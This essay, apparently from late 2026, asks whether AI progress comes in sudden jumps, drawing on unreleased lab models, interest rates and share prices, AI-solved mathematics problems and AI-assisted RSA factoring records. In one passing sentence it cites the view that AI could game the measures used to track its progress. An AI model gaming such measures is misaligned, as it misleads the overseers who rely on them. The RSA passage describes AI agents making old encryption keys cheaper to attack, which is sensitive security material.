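The announcement must still have helped. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, where once somebody has done it, others know it's possible and put in the effort. Suppose a lab has five promising directions, exactly one of which works, and can test only two. It has a 40% chance of testing the right one. If a rival's announcement rules out three of the five, the chance rises to 100%, even though the rival hasn't explained anything.

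According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with limited public information. A laboratory that wants to keep a method to itself therefore has to hide the result as well, which is difficult if it makes its money by selling that result.

### Models that only insiders have used

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers and that the companies had struggled to make the models safe enough to release.

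The sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" isn't a measurement, but some of the results are public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Outsiders can study the proofs but not the models, so they can't tell how the models compare with previous ones on anything else.

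A laboratory will normally have a better model than the one it sells. If it tests each model for four months before release, its best private model is always about four months ahead, even when progress is perfectly smooth. The shock among researchers is stronger evidence of a discontinuity, because some of them had presumably used the earlier internal versions. It still isn't proof, since people can also be shocked by how fast a steady trend is moving.

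Mills also reports a debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back even when that is costly.

If the companies did stop releasing their best models, the lags in the table would mean much less, because each lag starts at a model's public release. Rivals would also be unable to train on those models' answers. Epoch AI considers such training the most helpful shortcut for laboratories with less computing power, so the real gap could widen while the measured gap shrank.

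### A jump for outsiders or for everyone?

Suppose a laboratory's best model scores 100 on some test in January. Its internal versions gain five points a month, but it releases nothing until December, when the score is 155. At a second laboratory, the score stays near 100 until November, when one change to the training method takes it to 155. That laboratory also waits until December to release its model, so outsiders see the same jump of 55 points at both and can't tell which laboratory improved gradually.

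Only the second laboratory's jump counts against the claim that gains arrive in small steps. Telling the two apart requires the laboratory's dated internal scores.

Christiano acknowledged in 2021 that rivals can't always see the gains. He wrote that when something new in AI seems to burst onto the scene, the cause is mostly a big private project whose developers say nothing about it for a while. They might put in 20 person-years of work and watch the results improve, while an outsider "just sees a discontinuity". He thought such cases were becoming rarer.

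For several years the pace of releases supported him. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that the average time between leading releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. At a constant rate of progress, a wait of 51 days instead of 213 makes each visible step about three-quarters smaller. The reports from November 2026 suggest the opposite, because laboratories that hold back models they can't make safe will produce larger apparent jumps if they ever release them.

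An apparent jump is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on advance warning. Google DeepMind's plan to test its safety methods on each generation of systems would work at the first laboratory in the example, because its staff can test all the intermediate versions. But governments and rivals would get no more notice from the first laboratory than from the second.

### How many people have to agree?

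John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, points out that fields also differ in how many people must recognize an improvement before it takes hold. Only a few traders need to notice a mispricing, because their buying and selling corrects it. A company can likewise sell a better product without convincing other manufacturers that it's better. But a scientific theory replaces another only when most people in the field recognize that it's better. If most of them don't understand statistics well enough to see a flaw in a theory, the theory survives until someone finds evidence against it that is easier to follow, such as an experiment that plainly contradicts it. Wentworth concludes that someone can out-think such a field by being better than its average member, even if they aren't better than its best.

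Readers objected that this makes mousetraps sound too easy. A shopper can't tell from the packet which trap catches 10% more mice, and established companies have the brands and shelf space. Wentworth agreed that the better trap would spread slowly, as people whose traps failed tried another kind. Another reader made what amounts to a limits-to-arbitrage objection, and Wentworth replied that traders who are right get richer, so the mispricing eventually disappears.

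An idea can be far more likely to succeed if it needs one supporter than if it needs most of a field. Suppose nine people each have an independent 20% chance of being convinced by a strange new idea. The chance that at least one is convinced is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%, while the chance that five or more are is about 2%.

A new AI method is most like the mousetrap, and in one respect it is easier to sell, because customers can try it on their own problems the day it is released. OpenAI could train its reasoning model without DeepSeek or Google agreeing that reinforcement learning would produce better reasoning. Before the training run, though, the method is more like a theory, because its inventor has to persuade whoever controls the computers. That might be a handful of people at a large laboratory, and the inventor needs to persuade only one laboratory.

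The comparison with the trader is less close. A trader who corrects a price corrects it for everybody. A single laboratory can also move the frontier by adopting a better method, but it keeps its lead until others find the method too.

Some knowledge stays private because it is hard to explain, even when nobody is hiding it. The specialist's optimism in the 2021 discussion is an example. Someone who has run 300 small experiments over five years may have a well-founded sense of which approach will work but be unable to explain it briefly.

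If a method already helps a little on a small model, researchers can demonstrate it instead of explaining why it should work. A method that does nothing until somebody tries it on a huge model is among the hardest to get funded, and if it finally works, the laboratory will see a sudden improvement, just as outsiders will.

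## Have financial markets foreseen AI progress?

Unlike untested training methods, bonds and shares have public prices, which depend partly on how AI will affect the economy. If investors foresee a transformation, those prices should reflect it years in advance, even if every laboratory keeps its methods secret.

In *AGI and the EMH*, a January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) would be far higher if investors expected AI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, within a few decades.

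### Why a rich future, or no future, raises interest rates

People save so that they'll have money when they need it more. Someone who spends $50,000 this year and expects to spend $65,000 next year has little reason to save. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spending, a dollar next year is worth 50/65 of a dollar now, or 77 cents, and slight impatience brings that down to 76. This person will lend $1 only in return for about $1.31. If the whole economy is about to grow by 30%, everyone is in the same position, and borrowers have to offer about 31% interest.

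The general formula, known as the Ramsey rule, is

r = δ + m + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate, δ is impatience, m is the yearly chance of dying, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. (Chow and colleagues count m as part of impatience.) In the example, δ is 1%, m is zero, σ is 1 and g is 30%. With ordinary growth of 2%, the rate would be 3%. Adding a 5% yearly chance of human extinction would raise it to 8%, because savers may not live to spend the money.

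Chow and colleagues compared the rates on inflation-linked government bonds in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth. The periods overlap and the four economies move together, so the graphs contain fewer independent cases than they appear to. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) added formal tests and inflation forecasts from 89 countries, with similar results.

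The evidence on extinction risk is indirect. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life expectancy to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings fit the theory, but they concern individuals, and nobody has observed how a bond market behaves when investors fear human extinction.

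### How far should rates have risen?

Investors' uncertainty about AI greatly reduces the effect AI has on interest rates. Suppose the probability is *p* that, by the time a 30-year bond pays out, AI has made an extra dollar almost worthless to its owner, either by making people very rich or by causing human extinction. The bond is then worth about (1 − *p*) times what it would otherwise be, which raises its yearly rate by roughly −ln(1 − *p*)/30. A 50% chance adds about 2.3 percentage points, far less than the 28 points that separate 3% from 31%.

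Chow and colleagues used a fuller model, in which transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year. Starting from 2022, it gives these results:

| Chance of transformative AI | Added to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

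The 30-year real rate in the US was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and the rates in their data had never gone above 5%. They concluded that investors saw very little chance of transformative AI within ten years.

Rates have risen a lot since then. In August 2026, the US government sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real rate of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The ten-year real rate was 2.95% in early December, according to Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026), up from 1.6% at the end of 2022.

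The 30-year rate has therefore risen by about 1.4 points. If investors in 2022 had seen no chance of AI causing a transformation, and nothing else had changed since, the rough formula would give about a one-in-three chance of one within 30 years. Today's rates are hard to reconcile with a confident forecast of transformation within ten years, but they are consistent with a substantial chance of it within thirty.

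In March 2026, when the 30-year rate was 2.75%, Basil Halperin discussed the newer figures in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He still thought investors weren't expecting anything like 30% growth soon. But he said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5% growth, which would itself be astounding.

Much else has changed since 2022. Tipswatch attributes this year's rise in rates mostly to the inflation shock of the war in Iran, along with heavy borrowing by the government and companies. *Is It Real?* (Chinn 2026) shows that most of the increase in ten-year rates between February and September was in real rates, so expected inflation alone can't explain it. Some of the corporate borrowing pays for AI data centers, and Halperin thinks this borrowing is probably raising rates already. That would be an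 effect of AI, but it would reflect companies' current spending more than bond investors' expectations about the future.

### Can anyone collect on the bet?

An investor who thinks rates are too low can sell long-term bonds short, because bond prices fall when rates rise. Chow and colleagues estimated that a rise of three percentage points would cut the value of privately held US government bonds by about 12%, or $2 trillion, with longer-term bonds accounting for at least $1 trillion of the loss. They mention that Christiano had written publicly about shorting 30-year government bonds.

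Few investors can hold such a bet for decades, because someone who shorts a bond has to pay its interest in the meantime and may have to close the position at a loss if rates fall first. Chow and colleagues accept that the bet isn't strictly arbitrage. But it pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, which could happen long before AI transforms anything. Anyone who made the bet at the end of 2022 has seen rates rise, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI.

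Catastrophe is harder to price, because investors can't collect on a bet after extinction. Chow and colleagues reply that this would keep prices wrong only if disaster came so suddenly that investors never reacted to the danger. They also point out that a person who expects disaster can borrow now and spend the money. If there is a 50% chance that everyone will be dead in a year, the borrower repays $5 on average for a $10 loan at zero interest. But hardly anyone can borrow large sums for 30 years at close to the government's rate, and a few thousand worried people taking out bigger mortgages won't move a market worth $17 trillion.

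One answer to the objection that real rates move for other reasons is that growth of 30% would outweigh every other influence. That works for someone who is nearly sure of explosive growth within a few years. It doesn't help much if the chance of such growth is 20% by 2043, which would add only 1.1 percentage points to real rates. By comparison, the ten-year real rate rose by 0.29 points in ten days this November, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports.

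Other economists doubt that expected growth would raise interest rates so much. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth brings valuable new products, and not just more of the old ones, an extra dollar may be worth more in the future, which would encourage people to save.

Risk matters too, because people who are unsure of their future income save in case it turns out badly. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer from companies' spending on AI that long-term growth could average about 7% a year, with a lot of uncertainty. In their model, this raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point. If they are right, investors could be expecting a dramatic change without bond prices showing much sign of it.

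How expected AI progress affects interest rates also depends on who gains from it. Chow and colleagues argue that even if only a few people get rich, those people own most of the wealth and will determine the interest rate. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates rise even though people compete to accumulate wealth before AI arrives. They compete because wealth will determine who controls the AI workforce. Lenders give up a chance at that control, so they demand one-year rates of 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. But in a 2026 model by the same economist, AI lowers rates because the people who buy safe bonds aren't the ones who gain from AI. Since expected AI progress could plausibly raise or lower rates, a low interest rate is weak evidence about what investors expect.

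### What happens when a new model comes out?

Looking at the days around AI releases avoids some of these problems, because a war or a budget deficit is unlikely to coincide with every release. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studies 30 release dates from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. It tracks the yields on US government bonds (the yearly return to someone who buys at the current price) from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after.

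Bond yields fell around the releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the drop lasted at least six weeks. The analysis was repeated 5,000 times with random dates to check whether this was luck. Counting 15 days on either side of each release, and allowing for the number of bonds tested, luck would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time. With the full 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%.

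They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The typical forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 that looked like good news for AI progress.

That is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts. Taken literally, a simple version of the theory implies that each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or reduced the yearly chance of extinction or extreme abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by 1.5 percentage points, which is hard to believe when investors were putting so much money into AI.

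There are other explanations. AI profits may go to rich people who save most of them, which would push interest rates down. Faster growth may also make it easier for the government to repay its debts. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, published in The Two Cents, Kung, Lustig and Paron estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, and lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully allowed for it. But if investors thought repayment had become easier, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi found little change in its price.

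The market's reaction may also depend on whether a model's weights are open. Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fall around releases of closed models and rise around releases of open-weight ones.

A second study suggests a much smaller effect. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, estimated the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would remain once temporary shocks had passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but its changes over the three days around each of 26 AI releases added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. Budget news explained about a fifth of the overall rise and central bank meetings explained none of it, so Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle.

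Their figure works out to about 0.01 points per release, a tenth of what Andrews and Farboodi found. The two studies measure different rates, but the larger fall must come mostly from outside those three days. Andrews and Farboodi say the fall starts 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because outside testers already have the model. The fall could also be a coincidence, since 16 of their release dates were in 2025 and the 61-trading-day windows around them overlap enough to cover most of a year several times over.

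### AI shares as insurance

Andrews and Farboodi found little consistent reaction in the share prices of either the S&P 500 or Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI laboratories use. Share prices are also harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but if it also raises interest rates, investors will pay less today for each dollar of those profits. A risk of extinction lowers share prices whatever happens to growth.

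High prices for AI shares may even reflect fear of AI. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models investors who buy them as partial insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI. If a sudden advance raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, the household ends up with 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of what it had. Meanwhile, AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their dividends grow to 3.2 times their earlier level, while other companies' dividends grow to only 1.2 times. Because AI shares pay out most when the household most needs money, it will pay extra for them beforehand.

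The model gives these prices per dollar of yearly dividends:

| Yearly chance of the advance | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 1% | $26.50 | $13.30 |
| 1%, with a 20% risk that it causes extinction | $20.50 | $12.00 |

Actual price-dividend ratios for American shares are several times higher than these, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing the columns. The premium also depends on households being unable to invest in private AI companies. If they could, they could insure themselves fully, and most of the premium would disappear.

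AI agents wrote most of *Hedging the Singularity* from an outline by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. Chen says in the preface that one result, about when households would want to block AI development, is wrong as written because of a flaw in the outline. The insurance argument doesn't rely on that result. It shows that an expensive AI share could reflect optimism about profits, fear of unemployment or both, but no one has yet estimated how much of the price reflects the share's value as insurance.

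### How quickly did investors react to DeepSeek?

DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, a public holiday in the US. Investors had the next four trading days to read the paper and try the model, and Nvidia's shares rose over that week. On Monday, January 27, the shares fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company at the time.

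One explanation is that investors were slow to react. DeepSeek had published its claim of very cheap training in December, with an earlier model called V3, so the main reason to worry about chip sales had been public for a month.

Another possible explanation is that the news that mattered to investors came later, when DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart over the weekend. Investors could then see that the model was popular and that other investors would be talking about it. A trader who had understood the paper on January 21 might still have waited, because a bet against Nvidia makes money only once others agree.

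It also wasn't obvious that the shares should fall at all. If AI becomes cheaper to train and run, customers may use so much more of it that chip sales rise. Nvidia regained about 9% the next day and reached a record high in June. We can't tell from the price alone whether the fall was a mistake or a reasonable reaction followed by good news. But investors took a week to react to a public document that supposedly justified a loss of $590 billion, which is a long time for a heavily traded share.

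In February 2026, an essay by the research firm Citrini described a scenario in which AI causes mass unemployment by 2028, and some people blamed it for a fall in the stock market. Halperin takes the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look. If the essay did cause the fall, it could equally mean that many investors hadn't considered the possibility until they came across a vivid story about it.

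### Does a surprise prove that the market was wrong?

Forecasters who don't trade were surprised as well. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September. AI experts did better than superforecasters but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

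That ranking fits the idea of relative efficiency, since the people closest to the research were the most accurate. But company leaders also have a commercial reason to be optimistic, and they would have been wrong if progress had stalled.

Investors seem to have underestimated AI too. Nvidia's shares rose roughly tenfold between the release of ChatGPT and the end of 2025, which wouldn't have happened if buyers in 2022 had been confident of what was coming. Even so, the 2022 price may have been fair. A share with a 5% chance of being worth $1,000 in three years and a 95% chance of being worth about $53 has an expected value of about $100. If it reaches $1,000, the market will seem to have missed it, but a buyer who paid $100 had no reason to expect a profit. People also picked Nvidia as an example after its shares had risen.

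Many surprises in the same direction would be better evidence, because nobody should be able to predict which way a good forecast will move next. Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus forecasts, which moved toward earlier dates for AI around 17 of 30 releases. A fair coin gives at least 17 heads in 30 tosses about 29% of the time, so the count shows no clear bias, though it ignores the size of each move. Todd's forecasters missed in the same direction on many questions, but those questions were closely related. If AI improves faster than expected, revenue and test scores will both beat their forecasts, so the two misses are not fully independent.

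To show that the market was inefficient, someone would need a trading rule, written down in advance, that repeatedly earned abnormal returns from AI news. One hugely profitable bet on Nvidia or on rising interest rates isn't enough.

A fair price can still be a poor guide to what happens. If investors in 2022 gave rapid AI progress a 5% chance, and that was the best estimate possible from public information, people who planned only for the most likely outcome were still unprepared for it. Someone at an AI lab who had seen unreleased results might reasonably have put the chance much higher, but their savings would have been far too small to move the price of a government bond.

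## Do heavily searched fields still hold unclaimed discoveries?

Mathematics offers a clearer test than share prices of the claim that crowded fields have no easy gains left. Share prices don't show whether investors missed something, because nobody knows what probability they should have put on rapid AI progress. In mathematics, the open problems are public, able people have worked on many of them for decades, and mathematicians can check the answers. In 2026, AI systems began solving these problems in large numbers.

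djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, then counted how many now have a solution. Of the top 100, 32 got theirs in the previous six months. The whole period from 1992 to 2025 produced fewer, and its best year produced four. The ranking measures fame better than effort, since mathematicians often mention a problem because their theorems depend on it. Still, a problem that famous has rarely gone untried.

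The best information about cost comes from a single release, the 372 results from an unreleased model that OpenAI published on October 6. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. They estimate, very roughly, that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. A single AI agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

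That estimate leaves out the failures. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, all 4,000 cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Even the higher figure would pay a mathematician for only a month or so. (It doesn't include the cost of training the model, which few organizations could afford.)

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first impressions, Henry Wilton complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how it chose the problems or how often it failed. The figure of 4,000 gives a failure rate of about 91%, but if OpenAI picked problems the model seemed likely to solve, the model would do worse on a random sample.

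AI seems to be good at more than finding counterexamples, which are single cases that disprove a general claim. A computer can sometimes find one by checking millions of cases without much insight, but only 21% of OpenAI's results are counterexamples. djbinder found that, among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

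### Old tricks and new ideas

Some of the solutions use known techniques. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts about a favorite trick of his, which replaces a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used the trick, and two papers that rely on it, to solve two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative" even though they reuse a known trick.

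A result close to the Riemann hypothesis is harder to classify. The hypothesis says that certain points, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, all lie on the center line of a strip. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a sliver of the strip, and that sliver gets narrower farther along. OpenAI's model ruled out an eighth of the width on each side. As Leech and colleagues explain, the 199-page proof introduces a new sieve (a way of counting numbers by elimination), but its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. They quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said no one had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Six weeks later, an unreleased version of Claude helped prove the full hypothesis.

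Other solutions needed more than the existing literature. Hilbert's tenth problem asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this when the solutions must be whole numbers. The version for fractions stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers in terms of fractions using the required type of formula. The model's proof avoids that step and relies on two other new results from the same release.

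Nobody has checked all 372 papers to see how many rest on overlooked techniques. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) that the papers contain "clever new ideas", but adds that mathematicians have yet to understand them.

A field can overlook combinations of known techniques even when everyone in it is competent. Suppose mathematics has 1,000 techniques, split evenly among 20 specialties, and mathematicians know only their own specialty's 50. They will find the problems that need two techniques from the same specialty. But only 24,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs, or about 5%, fall within one specialty, and training more specialists wouldn't raise that share. Real mathematicians do borrow from other specialties, as Sauer did, but none of them knows all 1,000 techniques.

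### What the RSA records cost

RSA encryption depends on how hard it is to find two large prime numbers from their product. In 1991 the company behind it published a list of such products and offered cash prizes for factoring them. The record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 3, 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits.

According to kjfriedo's summary of Lu's technical report in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Cognition's Devin agents helped rewrite existing open-source software to run on graphics chips (GPUs), and Lu didn't need a new algorithm. The calculation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000 at market prices. Sieving, the step that took over three-quarters of that time, cost about a tenth as much as it had with the best publicly known methods.

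Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 by having Claude adapt existing factoring software for GPUs. The work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). That would cost about $925,000 at the price Lu used, but *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that Weis ran it on idle machines.

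Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the 2020 record, told Scientific American that RSA-260 was "certainly feasible" but "not exactly low-hanging fruit". He expected it to need about three times as much computation as the previous record. Hall points out in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that the prize contest ended well over a decade ago, so most people who spent $414,000 and put in months of skilled work would have gained only the record. Lu and Weis had access to many GPUs, and the record was also good publicity for their employers, which sell coding agents.

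Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, have since cut the cost of forging signatures with these old keys and found a cheaper way to factor them. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

### Better searchers, or neglected problems?

These results could mean that mathematics was efficient relative to human searchers, in Yudkowsky's sense, and then a more capable searcher arrived. They could also mean that easy gains had gone unclaimed because nobody was paid enough to look for them.

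Both readings allow for problems that took too much effort to solve until AI made the search easier. The second reading makes the stronger claim that people could have found a proof that was worth the effort, but didn't because whoever did the work would have gained too little from it. That is plausible in mathematics, since nobody can sell a theorem. Even the $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis was poor pay for someone with a 1% chance of winning it, although fame and a career were worth more.

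OpenAI's model succeeded more often on famous problems than on others. If neglect were the main reason for its results, it should have done best on obscure problems that few people had tried. Leech and colleagues report that 90 of the results concern problems on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important in mathematics. The model therefore got a result on at least 18% of the listed problems it tried, but on at most about 8% of the others. The comparison isn't clean, because OpenAI may have put more computing into the famous problems, as it apparently did for its result on the Riemann strip. Still, neglect seems an unlikely explanation for results on problems at the top of the list.

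The experience of the group theorist Xiaolei Wu also favors the first reading. Wu told Proofs and Prompts that OpenAI had solved almost all the major open problems in his field. He had tried many times to solve one of them with ChatGPT, and he blamed his failure on not having the newest model or enough computing power. An expert who cared about the answer was looking for it with AI's help, but the tools available to him weren't good enough.

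The RSA records fit the second reading better. The algorithm and software were public, the prize was no longer offered, and a team of good GPU programmers could probably have done the same work years earlier if somebody had paid them. AI agents made that labor cheaper but didn't supply a missing idea.

Hindsight makes it unreliable to judge the mathematical results by how obvious each proof looks now. A laboratory could run a better test with its next batch of proofs by holding back 50 of them, paying experts well to spend a year on the same problems without AI, and counting how many they solve. If they solve 30, money was the main obstacle. If they solve one, the fields were close to efficient for people, and no reasonable increase in pay would have changed much.

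### Does the same thing happen in AI research?

The two readings lead to different expectations for AI research. If mathematics had unclaimed discoveries mainly because nobody paid for them, AI research should have far fewer, since laboratories already pay enormous sums for better ways to train models. If AI is simply better at searching than people, AI research should still have unclaimed discoveries too, because that money paid for people to search.

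In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI systems to change AI research as they have changed mathematics. He argues that they are good at solving well-defined problems because they persist and connect ideas from different areas. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, so this skill gives them only part of what they want. AI laboratories care mostly about whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, so Patel thinks the same skill would be worth even more to them.

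His example of an overlooked idea is the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented it two years earlier, because many researchers had already recognized the value of its central mechanism, attention, which passes information between distant parts of a text. Two years is short compared with the 50 years that a conjecture has stayed open. If most good ideas in AI are overlooked for only that long, a perfect searcher would find about two years' worth of progress at once and then have to wait for new material. But the transformer is an idea that people did find, and nobody knows how long the undiscovered ones have been overlooked.

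A proof can be almost free to check, unlike most AI research. Of OpenAI's results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A laboratory whose agents propose thousands of changes to a training method still has to pay for large training runs to confirm the promising ones.

Patel answered a related objection from Cindy Wu in a follow-up interview, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026). Wu had argued on X that finding a measure of progress that AI can't game is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also described a study he and a student ran on models' initial training from 2019 to 2026, in which better data explained more of the improvement than better model designs did.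 Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better machine-generated text.

Agents could do much of that work, since a laboratory can try a new filter and measure the result. The work also sounds like a long series of small gains, which would speed up progress without causing a jump. The RSA work is comparable because it was also engineering toward a clear target. Sieving became ten times more efficient, but the record rose by only 33 bits because each extra bit makes a number harder to factor. More efficient training could likewise lead to a modest improvement in what models can do.

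Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are more doubtful than Patel about how far these successes extend. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence, and they expect the pace of change in people and organizations to matter more than AI's capabilities. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a $1 million reward, without being able to do either.

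Whether this matters depends on where the next big gain in AI comes from. Researchers have a clear test for whether a data filter is better, but not for whether the whole field should try something other than a transformer, at least until somebody has spent a lot of money on the alternative.

So far, the laboratories report different results. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic. According to Patel, it concluded that Anthropic's rate of progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in a year, probably mostly because the company used AI in its research. But Google DeepMind said in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still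 had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment.

These findings are compatible. If writing code takes 20% of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the project finishes only 25% faster, and the remaining time may be spent waiting for experiments. Google DeepMind's position may also be changing. The News International reported that in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building newer AI systems was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

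In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself to the point of outperforming every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Google DeepMind's steady index is evidence for the lower figure, but perhaps not much, because a chart of how many of the 100 most-discussed mathematical problems AI had solved would have looked flat until the middle of 2026.
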